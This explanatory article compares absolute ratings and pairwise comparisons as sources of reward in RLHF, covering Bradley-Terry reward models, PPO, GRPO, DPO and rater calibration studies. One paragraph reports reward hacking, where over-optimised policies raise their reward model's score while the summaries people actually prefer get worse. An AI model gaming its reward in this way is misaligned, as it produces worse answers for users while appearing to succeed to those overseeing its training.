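# Absolute scores and comparisons as rewards in reinforcement learning from human feedback

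## How human judgments become a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it when nobody can write a formula for what they want, such as a helpful reply or a faithful summary. People judge a sample of answers, a second model learns to predict those judgments, and the predictions serve as the reward for training the language model. Developers use the second model mostly because training involves far more answers than anyone could pay people to read.

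A rater can score a single answer, say 4 out of 5, or pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. The first is an absolute score, which papers often call "pointwise", and the second is a comparison, or "pairwise" judgment. The two give different data, even though scores also imply an order. The choice between absolute and relative comes up again in the design of the second model and in the training algorithm. The best-known projects use absolute values at some of these points and relative ones at others.

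### From a judgment to a score

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on answers from many language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered only with the name of Jacob Zuma, who left office in 2018. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions change, and suggested checking a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer. The label records only that preference, so it doesn't show whether the rater cared about the fact or the caveat, or whether the winning answer was excellent or merely better than a wrong one. If the same person had rated each answer from 1 to 5, they might have given Flan-T5-XXL's a 1 and GPT-4's a 4, and the label would then also show how much better they thought GPT-4's answer was.

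In an ordinary training run, the answers come mainly from the policy, the usual name for the language model being trained. Formally, the policy is a probability distribution over answers to a prompt, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The policy already writes passable answers before RLHF begins. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe training InstructGPT, the OpenAI models that set the pattern for much later work, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations, using about 13,000 prompts, and then had people rank model answers to about 33,000 prompts.

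Developers train the reward model on those rankings. The standard version is a language model whose last layer, which predicts the next word, is replaced with one that outputs a single number, or scalar, for a prompt and an answer. This is called a "scalar reward model". A judge model (some papers write "generative reward model") is a language model that developers prompt or train to score an answer, or to choose between two, by writing out a verdict. Lambert's *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, reproduces a well-known prompt instructing the judge model to write a short explanation and then one of three letters, for the first answer, the second answer or a tie.

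How a scalar reward model learns depends on what the raters supplied. With absolute scores there is a target to hit, and the usual loss (the quantity that training makes as small as possible) is the squared error. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, give it in this form, where x is the prompt, y the answer, r(x, y) the model's output and s the rater's score:

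loss = (r(x, y) − s)²

If the rater gave an answer a 4 and the reward model outputs 2.5, the squared-error loss is 2.25, and training moves the output up towards 4. Each answer has its own loss, which doesn't depend on the other answers.

A comparison supplies no target number, so something has to link two outputs to one choice. The standard link is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a hidden positive strength, and the chance that one item beats another is its share of their combined strength. If each strength is e raised to the power of a score, the chance depends only on the difference between the two scores. Writing y⁺ for the answer the rater preferred and y⁻ for the other:

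probability of preferring y⁺ = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, liken this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap in points between two players predicts how often the stronger one wins. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice:

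loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Suppose a half-trained reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 1.2 and the Zuma answer −0.3. The difference of 1.5 gives a predicted chance of about 82% that a rater prefers Ramaphosa, and the loss is 0.20. If the two scores were swapped, the chance would fall to 18% and the loss would rise to 1.70, so training raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other's. Adding ten to both scores would change neither the chance nor the loss, so developers set a zero point by hand after training. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written demonstrations averaged zero.

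Training with either loss produces a network that takes in one prompt and one answer and outputs one number. That number has the same format whether the network was trained on ratings or comparisons.

### From a score to a policy update

Once the reward model is trained, training can continue without human raters. The policy generates answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. InstructGPT's last stage used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels.

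Left alone, this process goes wrong, because the reward model is only reliable on answers somewhat like the ones it trained on. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, pushed a series of policies harder and harder against one reward model and had people compare the results with human-written summaries. The summaries got better at first and then worse, until the reward model's scores ran opposite to what people preferred. Gaining reward in ways that do not improve the answer is known as reward hacking. The usual restraint is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which Stiennon and colleagues subtract from the reward:

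R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here π(y|x) is the probability of the answer under the current policy, π₀(y|x) is its probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy has become twice as likely to give the Ramaphosa answer and β is 0.1, the penalty is about 0.07 and the reward drops from 1.2 to 1.13. The average of the logarithm over the policy's answers is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, so the penalty is called the KL penalty. It also discourages the policy from settling on one stock answer. Sometimes the task itself depends on the penalty. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had raters judge only the style of a story's continuation and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent.

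A reward of 1.2 is poor if the policy usually earns 2 on the prompt, but good if it usually earns zero. Training algorithms therefore use the advantage, which *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) defines as the expected return of a choice minus the policy's average return from the same position. Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Subtracting the average, called the baseline, makes the update less noisy without changing it on average. The two algorithms that matter most here differ mainly in how they obtain the baseline.

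Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, trains another network, called the value function or critic, to estimate the expected reward. If the critic's estimate for the South African prompt is 0.5, the answer with a reward of 1.2 has an advantage of 0.7 and the one with a reward of −0.3 has an advantage of −0.8. Real implementations make these estimates token by token. PPO also limits each step, because once an answer's probability has changed by a set proportion since the policy sampled it, moving it further in the same direction no longer improves the training objective. The drawback of PPO is the memory and computation it needs. In the experiments of Stiennon and colleagues, the critic and the reward model were each as large as the policy.

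Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) keeps the step limit and drops the critic. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and the group's own average serves as the baseline. The formula, as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) gives it, also divides by the spread of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

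If four answers have rewards of 1.2, 0.8, −0.3 and −0.9, their mean is 0.2 and their standard deviation is about 0.84. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of 1.19, 0.71, −0.60 and −1.31. In a group with a mean reward of 2, the first answer would have a negative advantage, even with the same reward. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) subtracts the KL penalty from the training objective as a separate term, while *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO*, whose rewards come from a rule-based check of mathematical answers, leaves it out.

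GRPO takes absolute scores as input and converts them to relative ones, without requiring a human or model to compare two answers side by side.

### Three separate choices

Turning human judgments into a reward involves three choices between absolute and relative judgment: what to ask the rater, what the reward model should output, and what quantity the training algorithm should use. Raters can give comparisons without the other two steps using them. In InstructGPT, for example, raters ranked answers, the reward model gave each answer a single number, and PPO used that reward measured against a learned baseline.

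Ratings can also be used to train a reward model. Stiennon and colleagues describe an earlier summarisation system, by Böhm and colleagues (2019), that learned a reward function from human ratings of 2,500 news summaries and then trained a policy on it. Developers can also convert ratings into comparisons, and according to Lambert they most often keep only the order, so answers rated 5 and 2 become a preferred and a rejected answer, and the gap of 3 is lost. Meta included the size of the preference as a margin in the Bradley-Terry loss for Llama 2, but dropped the margin for Llama 3 after its benefit shrank at larger scale.

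Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss, without a separate reward model. In the derivation given in the statistical survey by Liu and colleagues, the score of an answer is β times the logarithm in the KL penalty above, so each comparison adjusts the policy's own probabilities.

| What the rater is asked | What the reward model outputs | What the algorithm uses | Example |
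|---|---|---|---|
| To rank four to nine answers | One number per answer | Reward against a learned baseline (PPO) | Ouyang and colleagues |
| To rate summaries | One number per answer | That number, as a reward | Böhm and colleagues |
| To pick the better of two answers | Nothing; there is no reward model | The comparison itself (DPO) | Liu and colleagues |
| Nothing; a program checks the answer | One number per answer | Reward against the group average (GRPO) | *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* |

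"Scalar versus pairwise" can refer to several different contrasts. One experiment may compare squared error on ratings with the Bradley-Terry loss on comparisons, in which case both reward models are scalar. Another may compare a scalar reward model with a judge that reads two answers together, and both may have been trained on the same human comparisons. A third may change only the algorithm and keep the reward model fixed. A better result for "pairwise" in one of these experiments is weak evidence about the others.

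Raters can also be asked for feedback other than scores and comparisons. A Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences mentions partial rankings and written remarks in its *Conclusion*, and notes that ratings carry information about magnitude but introduce calibration problems.

### Why early work asked for comparisons

Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents well before anyone applied the method to large language models. They showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which showed better behaviour. People could also call the clips equal or decline to compare them. The researchers avoided asking for scores mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons, especially on the robot tasks and on behaviours with no built-in score, such as a backflip.

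"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" compared two reward models, using a program that knew the true reward in place of a human rater. One model was fitted to the program's comparisons and the other to the true reward totals by squared error. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, which the paper attributes to the widely varying scale of the rewards. On Atari, where the rewards had been reduced to little more than a plus or minus sign, the two methods gave quite different results from game to game, but neither was better overall. The program made no rating errors, so the experiment doesn't show whether people are more consistent when they compare than when they score. It hints that much of the trouble with absolute scores came from their scale, but the robot tasks and Atari games differ in too many other ways to settle that.

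Another early argument, from Arbital's *Optimizing with comparisons*, is that comparisons are most useful at the start of training, when every output is bad. A rater using a five-point scale might give every output a one, and a reward model could learn little from that. A rater asked to compare the outputs still has to pick the least bad one.

The language-model papers adopted comparisons with fairly little new evidence. Ziegler and colleagues report in a footnote that people struggled to give consistent, fine-grained scores in early trials, and that comparisons were "almost as useful" on synthetic tasks, which suggests that clean scores held slightly more information. They had raters pick the best of four continuations so that each reading of the prompt covered more samples. Stiennon and colleagues returned to pairs and supported the choice with a footnote citing research on evaluating dialogue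 systems.

To collect comparisons faster, InstructGPT's labelers ranked several answers to each prompt; a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. These pairs overlap heavily, and when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step fixed this. The project also collected absolute scores from 1 to 7, but used them to evaluate the finished models. Even with comparisons, labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time; random choice would give 50%.

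## Why absolute ratings differ between raters and over time

When Ziegler and colleagues tried asking for scores, people struggled to use the scale consistently. Part of the trouble is that a rating depends on the person who gives it as well as on the answer. A simple equation separates the two:

rating = offset + stretch × quality + noise

The equation assumes that an answer's quality is the same for every rater. The offset is the amount a rater adds to or subtracts from every score, and the stretch is how much the rater's score changes when quality rises by one unit. Both are specific to the rater and can change over time. Noise covers variation between ratings from temporary causes, such as a misread sentence.

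The equation can describe four common faults. A severe rater has a low offset and gives a 2 where a colleague gives a 3. A rater with a large stretch gives mostly 1s and 5s, while one with a small stretch mostly gives scores near the middle of the scale. Some raters anchor on recent items, so their offset shifts with what they have just read. They might give a passable answer a 4 after three terrible ones and a 2 after three excellent ones. Rater drift is a slower change, over hours or months, in how the same person uses the scale, perhaps because they get tired or learn to notice more errors.

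### How two good raters produce a wrong order

Suppose two raters who make no random errors score three answers to the same prompt, with quality 1, 2 and 3. Rater A adds 2 to each answer's quality and reports 3, 4 and 5, while rater B reports 1, 2 and 3.

| | Quality 1 | Quality 2 | Quality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A reports | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Rater B reports | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose A happens to rate the middle answer and B the best one. The pooled data then hold a 4 for the middle answer and a 3 for the best, and a reward model trained on them by squared error learns to prefer the middle answer. Yet either rater, looking at both answers, would have picked the right one. A would have had 5 against 4 in mind, and B 3 against 2. When both judgments come from one rater at one moment, the offset drops out:

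difference in ratings = stretch × difference in quality + difference in noise

When one rater scores both answers and the stretch is positive, the rater's severity cannot change which answer gets the higher score, but noise can, especially when the answers are close in quality or the stretch is small. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, the stretch is 1, and the answers differ in quality by 1. A single rater then orders them correctly about 92% of the time. If a different rater scores each answer, and offsets vary between raters with a standard deviation of 0.5, this falls to about 84%.

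Severity matters less when many people rate each answer. If A and B both rate both answers, the middle one averages 3 and the best one 4, which is the right order. Severity distorts the ratings most when each answer gets only one or two ratings, or when the harsh raters happen to get the better answers. A single rater whose standards drift can also end up rating the better answers more harshly. If a developer collects ratings in rounds while the policy improves, and the rater's standards rise along with it, a 4 in the last round represents a better answer than a 4 in the first.

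### Correcting each rater's scores

The usual fix is to standardise each rater's scores by subtracting the rater's average and dividing by their standard deviation. If A and B had each rated all three answers, both sets of scores would become −1.22, 0 and 1.22.

Standardising each rater's scores works only if the raters saw answers of similar quality. Suppose rater A rates two answers of quality 1 and one of quality 2, while rater B rates one of quality 2 and two of quality 3. After standardising, A's quality-2 answer scores 1.41 and B's quality-3 answers score 0.71, so the worse answer ranks higher. A's offset doesn't affect this result. If A had reported quality exactly, the raw scores would have been in the right order and standardising would have made the order wrong, because it doesn't distinguish a harsh rater from one who got bad answers.

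Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, showed the same fault in real rankings. WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, runs an annual contest in which people score each system's translations from 0 to 100, and the organisers standardise the scores. A raw score of 50 becomes 0 in a batch of four translations scored 25, 50, 50 and 75. It becomes 0.39 if the batch's scores are 0, 25, 50 and 75, and −0.39 if they are 25, 50, 75 and 100.

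Knowles then recalculated the official rankings for 2018 to 2020 without the top system in each. If standardising removed only differences between raters, the remaining systems would keep their order. They kept it in all 21 rankings where people had scored isolated sentences, but the order changed in 17 of the 25 where people had scored sentences in the context of their documents. Almost every batch of isolated sentences included every system, but whole documents take up more room in a batch, so raters working with documents saw different mixes of good and bad systems. Many of the changes were swaps between systems with similar scores.

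When raters all score a shared set of answers, a severe rater can be distinguished from one who was assigned worse answers. For six language pairs at WMT 2022, the raters all scored a common set of about 100 translated sentences in addition to their other work. Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, used those scores to compare raters on the same material. Among the English–Japanese raters, one never gave a score below 52, while most of the others gave at least some scores under 25. Another put 98 of 100 scores in three narrow clusters, close to marks on the slider. In a more extreme case, a rater used only the five values from 83 to 87. Shared sentences allow a fair estimate of each rater's offset and stretch, but standardising preserves the shape of a rater's scores, so someone who effectively uses three grades will still have only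 three after the correction. The shared set also takes up raters' time. The 17 English–Japanese raters went on to score a median of 800 further sentences each, so roughly a ninth of a typical rater's work went into calibration.

Changes within one rater are harder to correct. Knowles quotes the WMT organisers as saying that judges adjust their use of the scale to the general quality they see. Knowles and Lo found that people gave a sentence slightly lower scores when the organisers had deliberately damaged earlier sentences in the same document. This could be anchoring, or the sentence may deserve a lower score in a garbled document. The result is the opposite of a contrast effect, in which a decent sentence looks better after bad ones. They name fatigue and growing familiarity as likely causes of slow drift but measure neither. Some WMT raters scored a few sentences twice. The median difference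 between their first and second scores was 5 points or less for most raters, but as high as 29 for some. Separating drift from noise would take many repeats per rater, since drift moves most of the second scores in one direction and noise scatters them.

Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Human Sense*, used a different method for a reward model that scores generated video. They kept the human scores for videos on which four raters agreed or one differed by at most a point. They then trained a scoring model on those videos and used its scores to replace the human ones for the rest. Three video generators trained with the corrected rewards averaged 1.4 to 2.1 points higher on a set of quality measures than the same generators trained with raw rewards. They did not test the method against standardising, and differences in rater severity can skew which videos it keeps. On a five-point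 scale, a rater who is always two points too generous would disqualify most videos except the good ones, which are already too near the top of the scale to be overrated by two points.

### When the distortion has no simple form

An offset and a stretch describe a rater whose scale is a shifted or resized copy of everyone else's, but real scales can differ in more complicated ways. In an example from Wang and Shah's *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018), one reviewer's 0.2 means the same as another's 0.1, but the first reviewer's 0.3 means the same as the second's 0.9. No single offset and stretch can fix that. Even when a simple correction would suit the raters, there may be too few scores per person to estimate it. Wang and Shah quote John Langford, programme chair of the ICML machine learning conference in 2012, on adjusting reviewers' scores: "We experimented with reviewer normalization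 and generally found it significantly harmful."

Many researchers have concluded that without a believable model of the distortion, only the order of each person's scores is worth keeping. Wang and Shah prove that this is too pessimistic. They assume only that each rater gives higher scores to better items, and otherwise let the rater's scale bend in any way at all. Two raters each receive one of two items at random. Neither has ranked anything, so a method that uses only rankings has to guess and is right half the time. No fixed rule is guaranteed to do better, including the obvious one of choosing the item with the higher score. A rule with some randomness in it is:

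probability of choosing the higher-scored item = (1 + w) / 2, where w grows with the gap between the scores

One allowed choice is w = gap / (1 + gap). In the earlier example, A and B receive the middle and the best answer at random. If A gets the middle answer, it scores 4 and the best answer scores 3, so the gap is 1 and the rule picks the best answer 25% of the time. If A gets the best answer, it scores 5 and the middle answer scores 2, so the gap is 3 and the rule picks the best answer 87.5% of the time. The average is about 56%. The rule beats guessing for any pair of raters because whenever one of the two assignments gives the wrong order, the other gives the right order with a larger gap.

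So scores contain information that rankings lack, even when nobody knows how the raters use the scale. This information is probably of little practical use for RLHF. The theorem guarantees only some improvement over guessing, however small, and a developer can usually show both answers to one rater, whose ranking is then informative. Wang and Shah also have careful work such as peer review in mind. They note that in quick paid tasks, people's scores may not agree with their own rankings, and that rankings are often faster to give.

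### Experts who used both formats

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had the same people rate and compare the same paintings. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three genres, judged 50 paintings in their genre on composition, colour and three other qualities. They first rated every painting from 1 to 5. After a two-day break, they compared 612 pairs per genre, with ties allowed.

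The experts used the five-point scale very differently, even though they could consult reference paintings for its levels throughout. Their average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their ratings that were 1s or 5s ranged from 10% to 81%. Some of the difference in averages may come from the paintings, since each genre had its own panel of experts.

Agreement was higher for comparisons. Kendall's W, which is 1 when everyone produces the same ranking and 0 when the rankings have nothing in common, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Ties and noise are more likely causes of this gap than severity. Ratings produce many ties because there are 50 paintings and only five possible scores, and each expert's ranking from comparisons used about 24 judgments per painting, while the ranking from ratings used one. Severity cannot explain the gap, because W depends only on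 the order in which each expert placed the paintings, and adding a constant to an expert's scores doesn't change that order.

The two methods can be matched more closely by converting each expert's ratings into wins, losses and ties on the same 612 pairs. Fleiss' κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.373 for direct comparisons and 0.306 for the converted ratings. All five experts agreed on 42.4% of pairs when comparing directly and on 28.7% when the results came from their ratings. The advantage of comparisons was generally larger for vaguer qualities, such as artistic conception, than for colour.

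There are two reasons for caution about these figures. The experts always rated the paintings first, so they already knew them when they made the comparisons. The comparisons also took about 108 hours of expert time, while the ratings took 7. In 108 hours the panel could have rated everything about fifteen times, and averaging the repeated ratings would have removed some of their noise. Zhao and colleagues checked that the advantage survives with equal numbers of judgments and of experts, but that doesn't show it would survive with equal hours.

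### Ratings and comparisons that contradict each other

If ratings and comparisons measured the same quality with different amounts of error, they would disagree mainly on close calls. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested this on 500 pairs of answers from a small language model. One group of crowd workers rated each answer from 1 to 7, and another chose the better answer in each pair or called them equal. The order implied by the ratings disagreed with the direct choice on 59.4% of pairs.

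Most of the disagreement between ratings and comparisons involves ties. On about 45% of pairs, one format gave a tie and the other a winner, while the two gave opposite winners on only 14.2%. Ratings produced more ties than comparisons did (40.8% against 30.9%), partly because most answers scored above 4 and many got the maximum of 7. But among pairs where both formats gave a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time.

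It is unclear how much of this disagreement comes from the format. Thirteen people gave the ratings and 13 others made the comparisons, so it includes ordinary disagreement between people, although Zhao and colleagues describe the judgments as coming from the same annotators. On comparisons, a fourth worker matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, with half credit when just one side called a tie. Bansal and colleagues also tried a third format, in which people saw two answers together and scored both from 1 to 7. The order from these scores disagreed with the order from the separate ratings 58% of the time, almost as often as direct choices did. Either seeing two answers together changes what people value, or any second round of judgments would have disagreed about as much. A control group repeating the original format would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

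The paper favours the first explanation and supports it with raters' comments. For one pair, raters who compared the answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while raters who scored them separately marked the denser one down for ignoring the instructions. But the abstract reports that denser answers tend to do better in ratings, so the direction of the effect is doubtful.

Psychologists have known about such contradictions for decades. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments from 1971 in which people chose option A over option B but gave B the higher number when they valued each separately. One explanation is that people often have no existing preference to report, so they form one from whatever the question brings to mind. The rater equation can't represent this because it assumes that ratings and comparisons reflect the same underlying quality.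 If the two formats draw attention to different things, correcting the offset or stretch won't reconcile them.

### The case for ratings from machine translation

The best evidence for ratings comes from translation. For *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) collected ratings and comparisons of 800 German-to-English translations of TED talks. Sixteen university students scored single translations from 1 to 5, and fourteen others chose between two translations of the same sentence. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement.

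| | Five-point ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| The same, after standardising each rater | 0.28 | does not apply |
| The same, after also dropping inconsistent raters | 0.51 (8 of 16 left) | 0.39 (5 of 14 left) |
| Agreement of raters with themselves | 0.40 | 0.51 |

Raw agreement was low, and about equal for ratings and comparisons. Standardising improved agreement on the ratings, as one would expect when the raters judge a common set of translations. It could not improve the comparisons, which have no offset to remove. People were more consistent with themselves when comparing, but with so few raters the difference was not statistically significant. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020), a later overview by some of the same researchers, reports 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for comparisons,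 which makes ratings look clearly more reliable. However, those figures cover only the most consistent half of one group of raters and about a third of the other.

The reward model trained on ratings was also better than the one trained on comparisons. Its scores had a rank correlation of −0.22 with the amount of editing a translation needed, compared with −0.13 for the comparison model (more negative is better). Using the ratings model as the reward raised the translation system's BLEU score, a measure of overlap with a human translation, by 1.1 points, while using the comparison model raised it by 0.8.

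This favours ratings, though perhaps not because of human reliability. Scores also beat comparisons, by 1.2 points to 0.8, when Kreutzer and colleagues repeated the experiment with a program in place of the human raters, where human reliability played no part. With only 800 translations, scores probably gave the reward model more to learn from, since a comparison gives little information about how much better one translation is. The human ratings were also unusually good, because the researchers standardised them and averaged them over many raters. Ratings gathered with less care can be useless. An earlier project with 148,000 star ratings from users of an online shop failed to improve its translations, and its researchers suspected that the ratings were too unreliable.

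According to Knowles and Lo, WMT began with five-point scales. The organisers noticed in 2006 that people used the scales differently, and in 2008 they switched to rankings, which were faster to collect and produced more agreement. In 2016 they tried direct scores from 0 to 100 alongside the rankings, and in 2017 they made the scores the main method. In *Direct Assessment*, Graham (2016) gave two reasons for the switch: the scores correlated highly with the rankings, and collecting them would take about half the time or less. Knowles adds that a system lost more often in the rankings if raters compared it with strong rivals, and that a ranking could not show whether the best system was nearly perfect or just less bad than the others.

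WMT's experience applies only partly to RLHF. The contest ranks whole systems and averages hundreds of scores for each, which removes much of the noise and the differences in rater severity. A reward model has to distinguish between individual answers that may have only one or two judgments each. Comparisons have also returned to translation evaluation. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025), Zhao and colleagues report that annotators agreed more when they marked errors in two translations side by side than when they marked one translation at a time.

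### How steady comparisons are

Comparisons remove the offset but still contain a lot of noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people chose between two chatbot answers to their own past questions, one of which drew on personal details about them. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices, and picked the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". A difference in this direction is expected if judgments are noisy, but with so few comparisons it could be due to chance.

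If each person leans towards one answer in every pair and picks it with probability p each time, with no ties, the chance of the same choice twice is p² + (1 − p)². This equals 0.68 when p is 0.8. Under these simplified assumptions, 68% means that about one comparison in five goes against the rater's own leaning.

The painting experts were more consistent, with repeat agreement ranging from 78.3% to 93.3%, but they had professional training and saw the repeats within the same phase of work, sometimes only ten pairs later. The chatbot study also chose pairs of answers that differed greatly in how they used personal information, and preferences about that depend on taste as much as quality.

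Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistency in ratings is partly systematic, which means that collecting more judgments of the same pair would not average it all away. In data from PRISM and a second dataset about harmful content, removing the least consistent raters moved the average rating by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale and changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. If those raters had merely been noisier, removing them would have left the averages roughly unchanged. They may have been answering without any real opinion, as Ghafouri and colleagues suggest, or they may have held different views from the remaining raters. In the second case, filtering for consistency would also remove a point of view, and using comparisons instead of ratings would not prevent that.

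## Turning comparisons into a scalar reward

Scalar reward models are usually trained on comparisons, even though comparisons are noisy. They use the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the comparisons into one number per answer. These numbers look like ratings, but their zero point can differ from prompt to prompt, and the gaps between them depend on how much raters disagree as well as on quality.

### What a comparison leaves open

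A rater's overall harshness or leniency affects both answers equally, so it cancels in a comparison, as it does in the difference between two ratings from the same person. A bias that affects only one of the answers, such as a dislike of bullet points, can still change the choice.

How often a rater picks the better answer depends on the noise in their judgment. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out assumptions that lead to the Bradley-Terry formula: every answer has one true score, each rater perceives that score plus a personal error, and the difference between the errors on two answers follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than a normal distribution. If the difference follows a normal distribution instead, the result is the Thurstone model of 1927.

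A constant added to both of the reward model's scores cancels too. Scores of 2 and 1 give a 0.73 chance of preferring the first answer, and so do scores of 102 and 101. Developers normally compare only answers to the same prompt, so the constant can be different for every prompt. If r fits the comparisons, then for any function c of the prompt, this fits them equally well:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

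A reward model could score two answers to a cooking question 2 and 1, and two answers to a tax question 102 and 101. The worse tax answer would then score far above the better cooking answer, although nobody had compared the two. Ouyang and colleagues shifted all their scores by one constant, which sets the overall level but doesn't change the gaps between prompts.

These levels can be hard to interpret, although they are not random, since the network uses the same weights for every prompt. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a Bradley-Terry reward model from NVIDIA whose scores on a standard test ranged from −33.50 to 2.65. An answer that scored −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair. The team also trained a model by regression on ratings from 0 to 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful, and its scores mostly stayed in that range.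 A developer could use the regression model to discard every answer below 3, but the Bradley-Terry model only helps to choose among answers to the same prompt. The training algorithm determines whether the arbitrary levels affect the policy.

### What the size of a score gap means

The Bradley-Terry formula does give the gap between two scores a meaning. A gap of 1 stands for a 73% chance of preferring the higher-scored answer, a gap of 2 for 88% and a gap of 3 for 95%. Turned around, with p as the share of raters who prefer the first answer, the formula becomes

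score gap = log(p / (1 − p))

The gap between two answers' rewards reflects how much raters agree, which depends on the raters as well as the answers. Suppose 70% of hurried raters prefer the better of two answers, and 95% do when they take more time. The gap grows from 0.85 to 2.94, although the answers haven't changed. Differences in taste among raters also shrink the gap.

Gaps are also a poor measure of how much a difference matters. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, describe two pairs of answers. The answers in the first pair are identical except for an obvious spelling mistake, while the second pair has one answer with accurate health information and one with dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would agree on the better answer in each pair, so the formula assigns both pairs a similarly large gap.

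When raters are unanimous, p is 1 and the formula gives no finite gap. The loss keeps falling as the gap grows, from 0.0067 at a gap of 5 to 0.00005 at a gap of 10. In practice, the gap stops growing because the developer ends training or because the same weights must also fit other comparisons. Large gaps are hard to estimate even when raters are not unanimous, because raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 changes the gap by 2.3, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.51 changes it by only 0.04. Sun and colleagues conclude from their own analysis that raters should compare answers of fairly similar quality.

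Most preference datasets contain only one judgment of each pair, so every pair looks unanimous. A reward model can estimate p only by pooling pairs it treats as similar, and this fails if it memorises individual pairs. When Wang and colleagues trained on about 6,800 comparisons for more than one pass, the loss on held-out comparisons rose drastically. They trained their regression models for two passes.

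### When the majority and the average disagree

Suppose ten people rate two answers, A and B, to the same prompt.

| | Score for A | Score for B | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six raters | 4 | 3 | A |
| Four raters | 1 | 5 | B |
| Mean of all ten | 2.8 | 3.8 | B |

If the same people compare the answers, A wins 60% of the time, and a Bradley-Terry model fitted to those choices puts A ahead by 0.41. A model fitted to the ratings puts B ahead by 1 point. Differences in how harshly people rate cannot explain the conflict, because everyone rated both answers. Six people rated A 1 point higher, and the other four rated B 4 points higher. The models disagree because the comparisons record which answer each person preferred but not by how much.

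B is the right winner if a point means the same thing from every rater and everywhere on the scale, and if strong feelings should count more than mild ones. The first assumption may be false, because the four who preferred B may use a wider range of scores. Standardising each person's two scores gives +1 to the answer they prefer and −1 to the other, so A averages 0.2, B averages −0.2, and A wins. But with only two scores per person, standardising also removes real differences in how strongly people feel. A developer would need many more ratings from each person to distinguish someone who feels strongly about this pair from someone who gives 1s and 5s to everything.

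Suppose six of ten people prefer response A and four prefer response B. A is the right winner if each person should have one vote, however strongly they feel. A is also the better guess if all ten are estimating the same quality and are equally likely to be wrong, although a six-to-four split is weak evidence. This second argument fails if A contains a medical error that only the four noticed. If A contains a joke that the four found offensive, nobody has made a mistake. The developer then has to decide how to weigh six people's mild pleasure against four people's strong dislike, which more comparisons of the same kind wouldn't settle.

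The strength of preferences also matters when everyone agrees, because training involves trade-offs between prompts. Whitfill and Slocum assume a single set of preferences, the developer's, and imagine a choice between two language models. The first is better by 100 units on one prompt, where it fixes a critical medical error. The second is better by 0.2 units on each of two other prompts. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, but the first is far more valuable.

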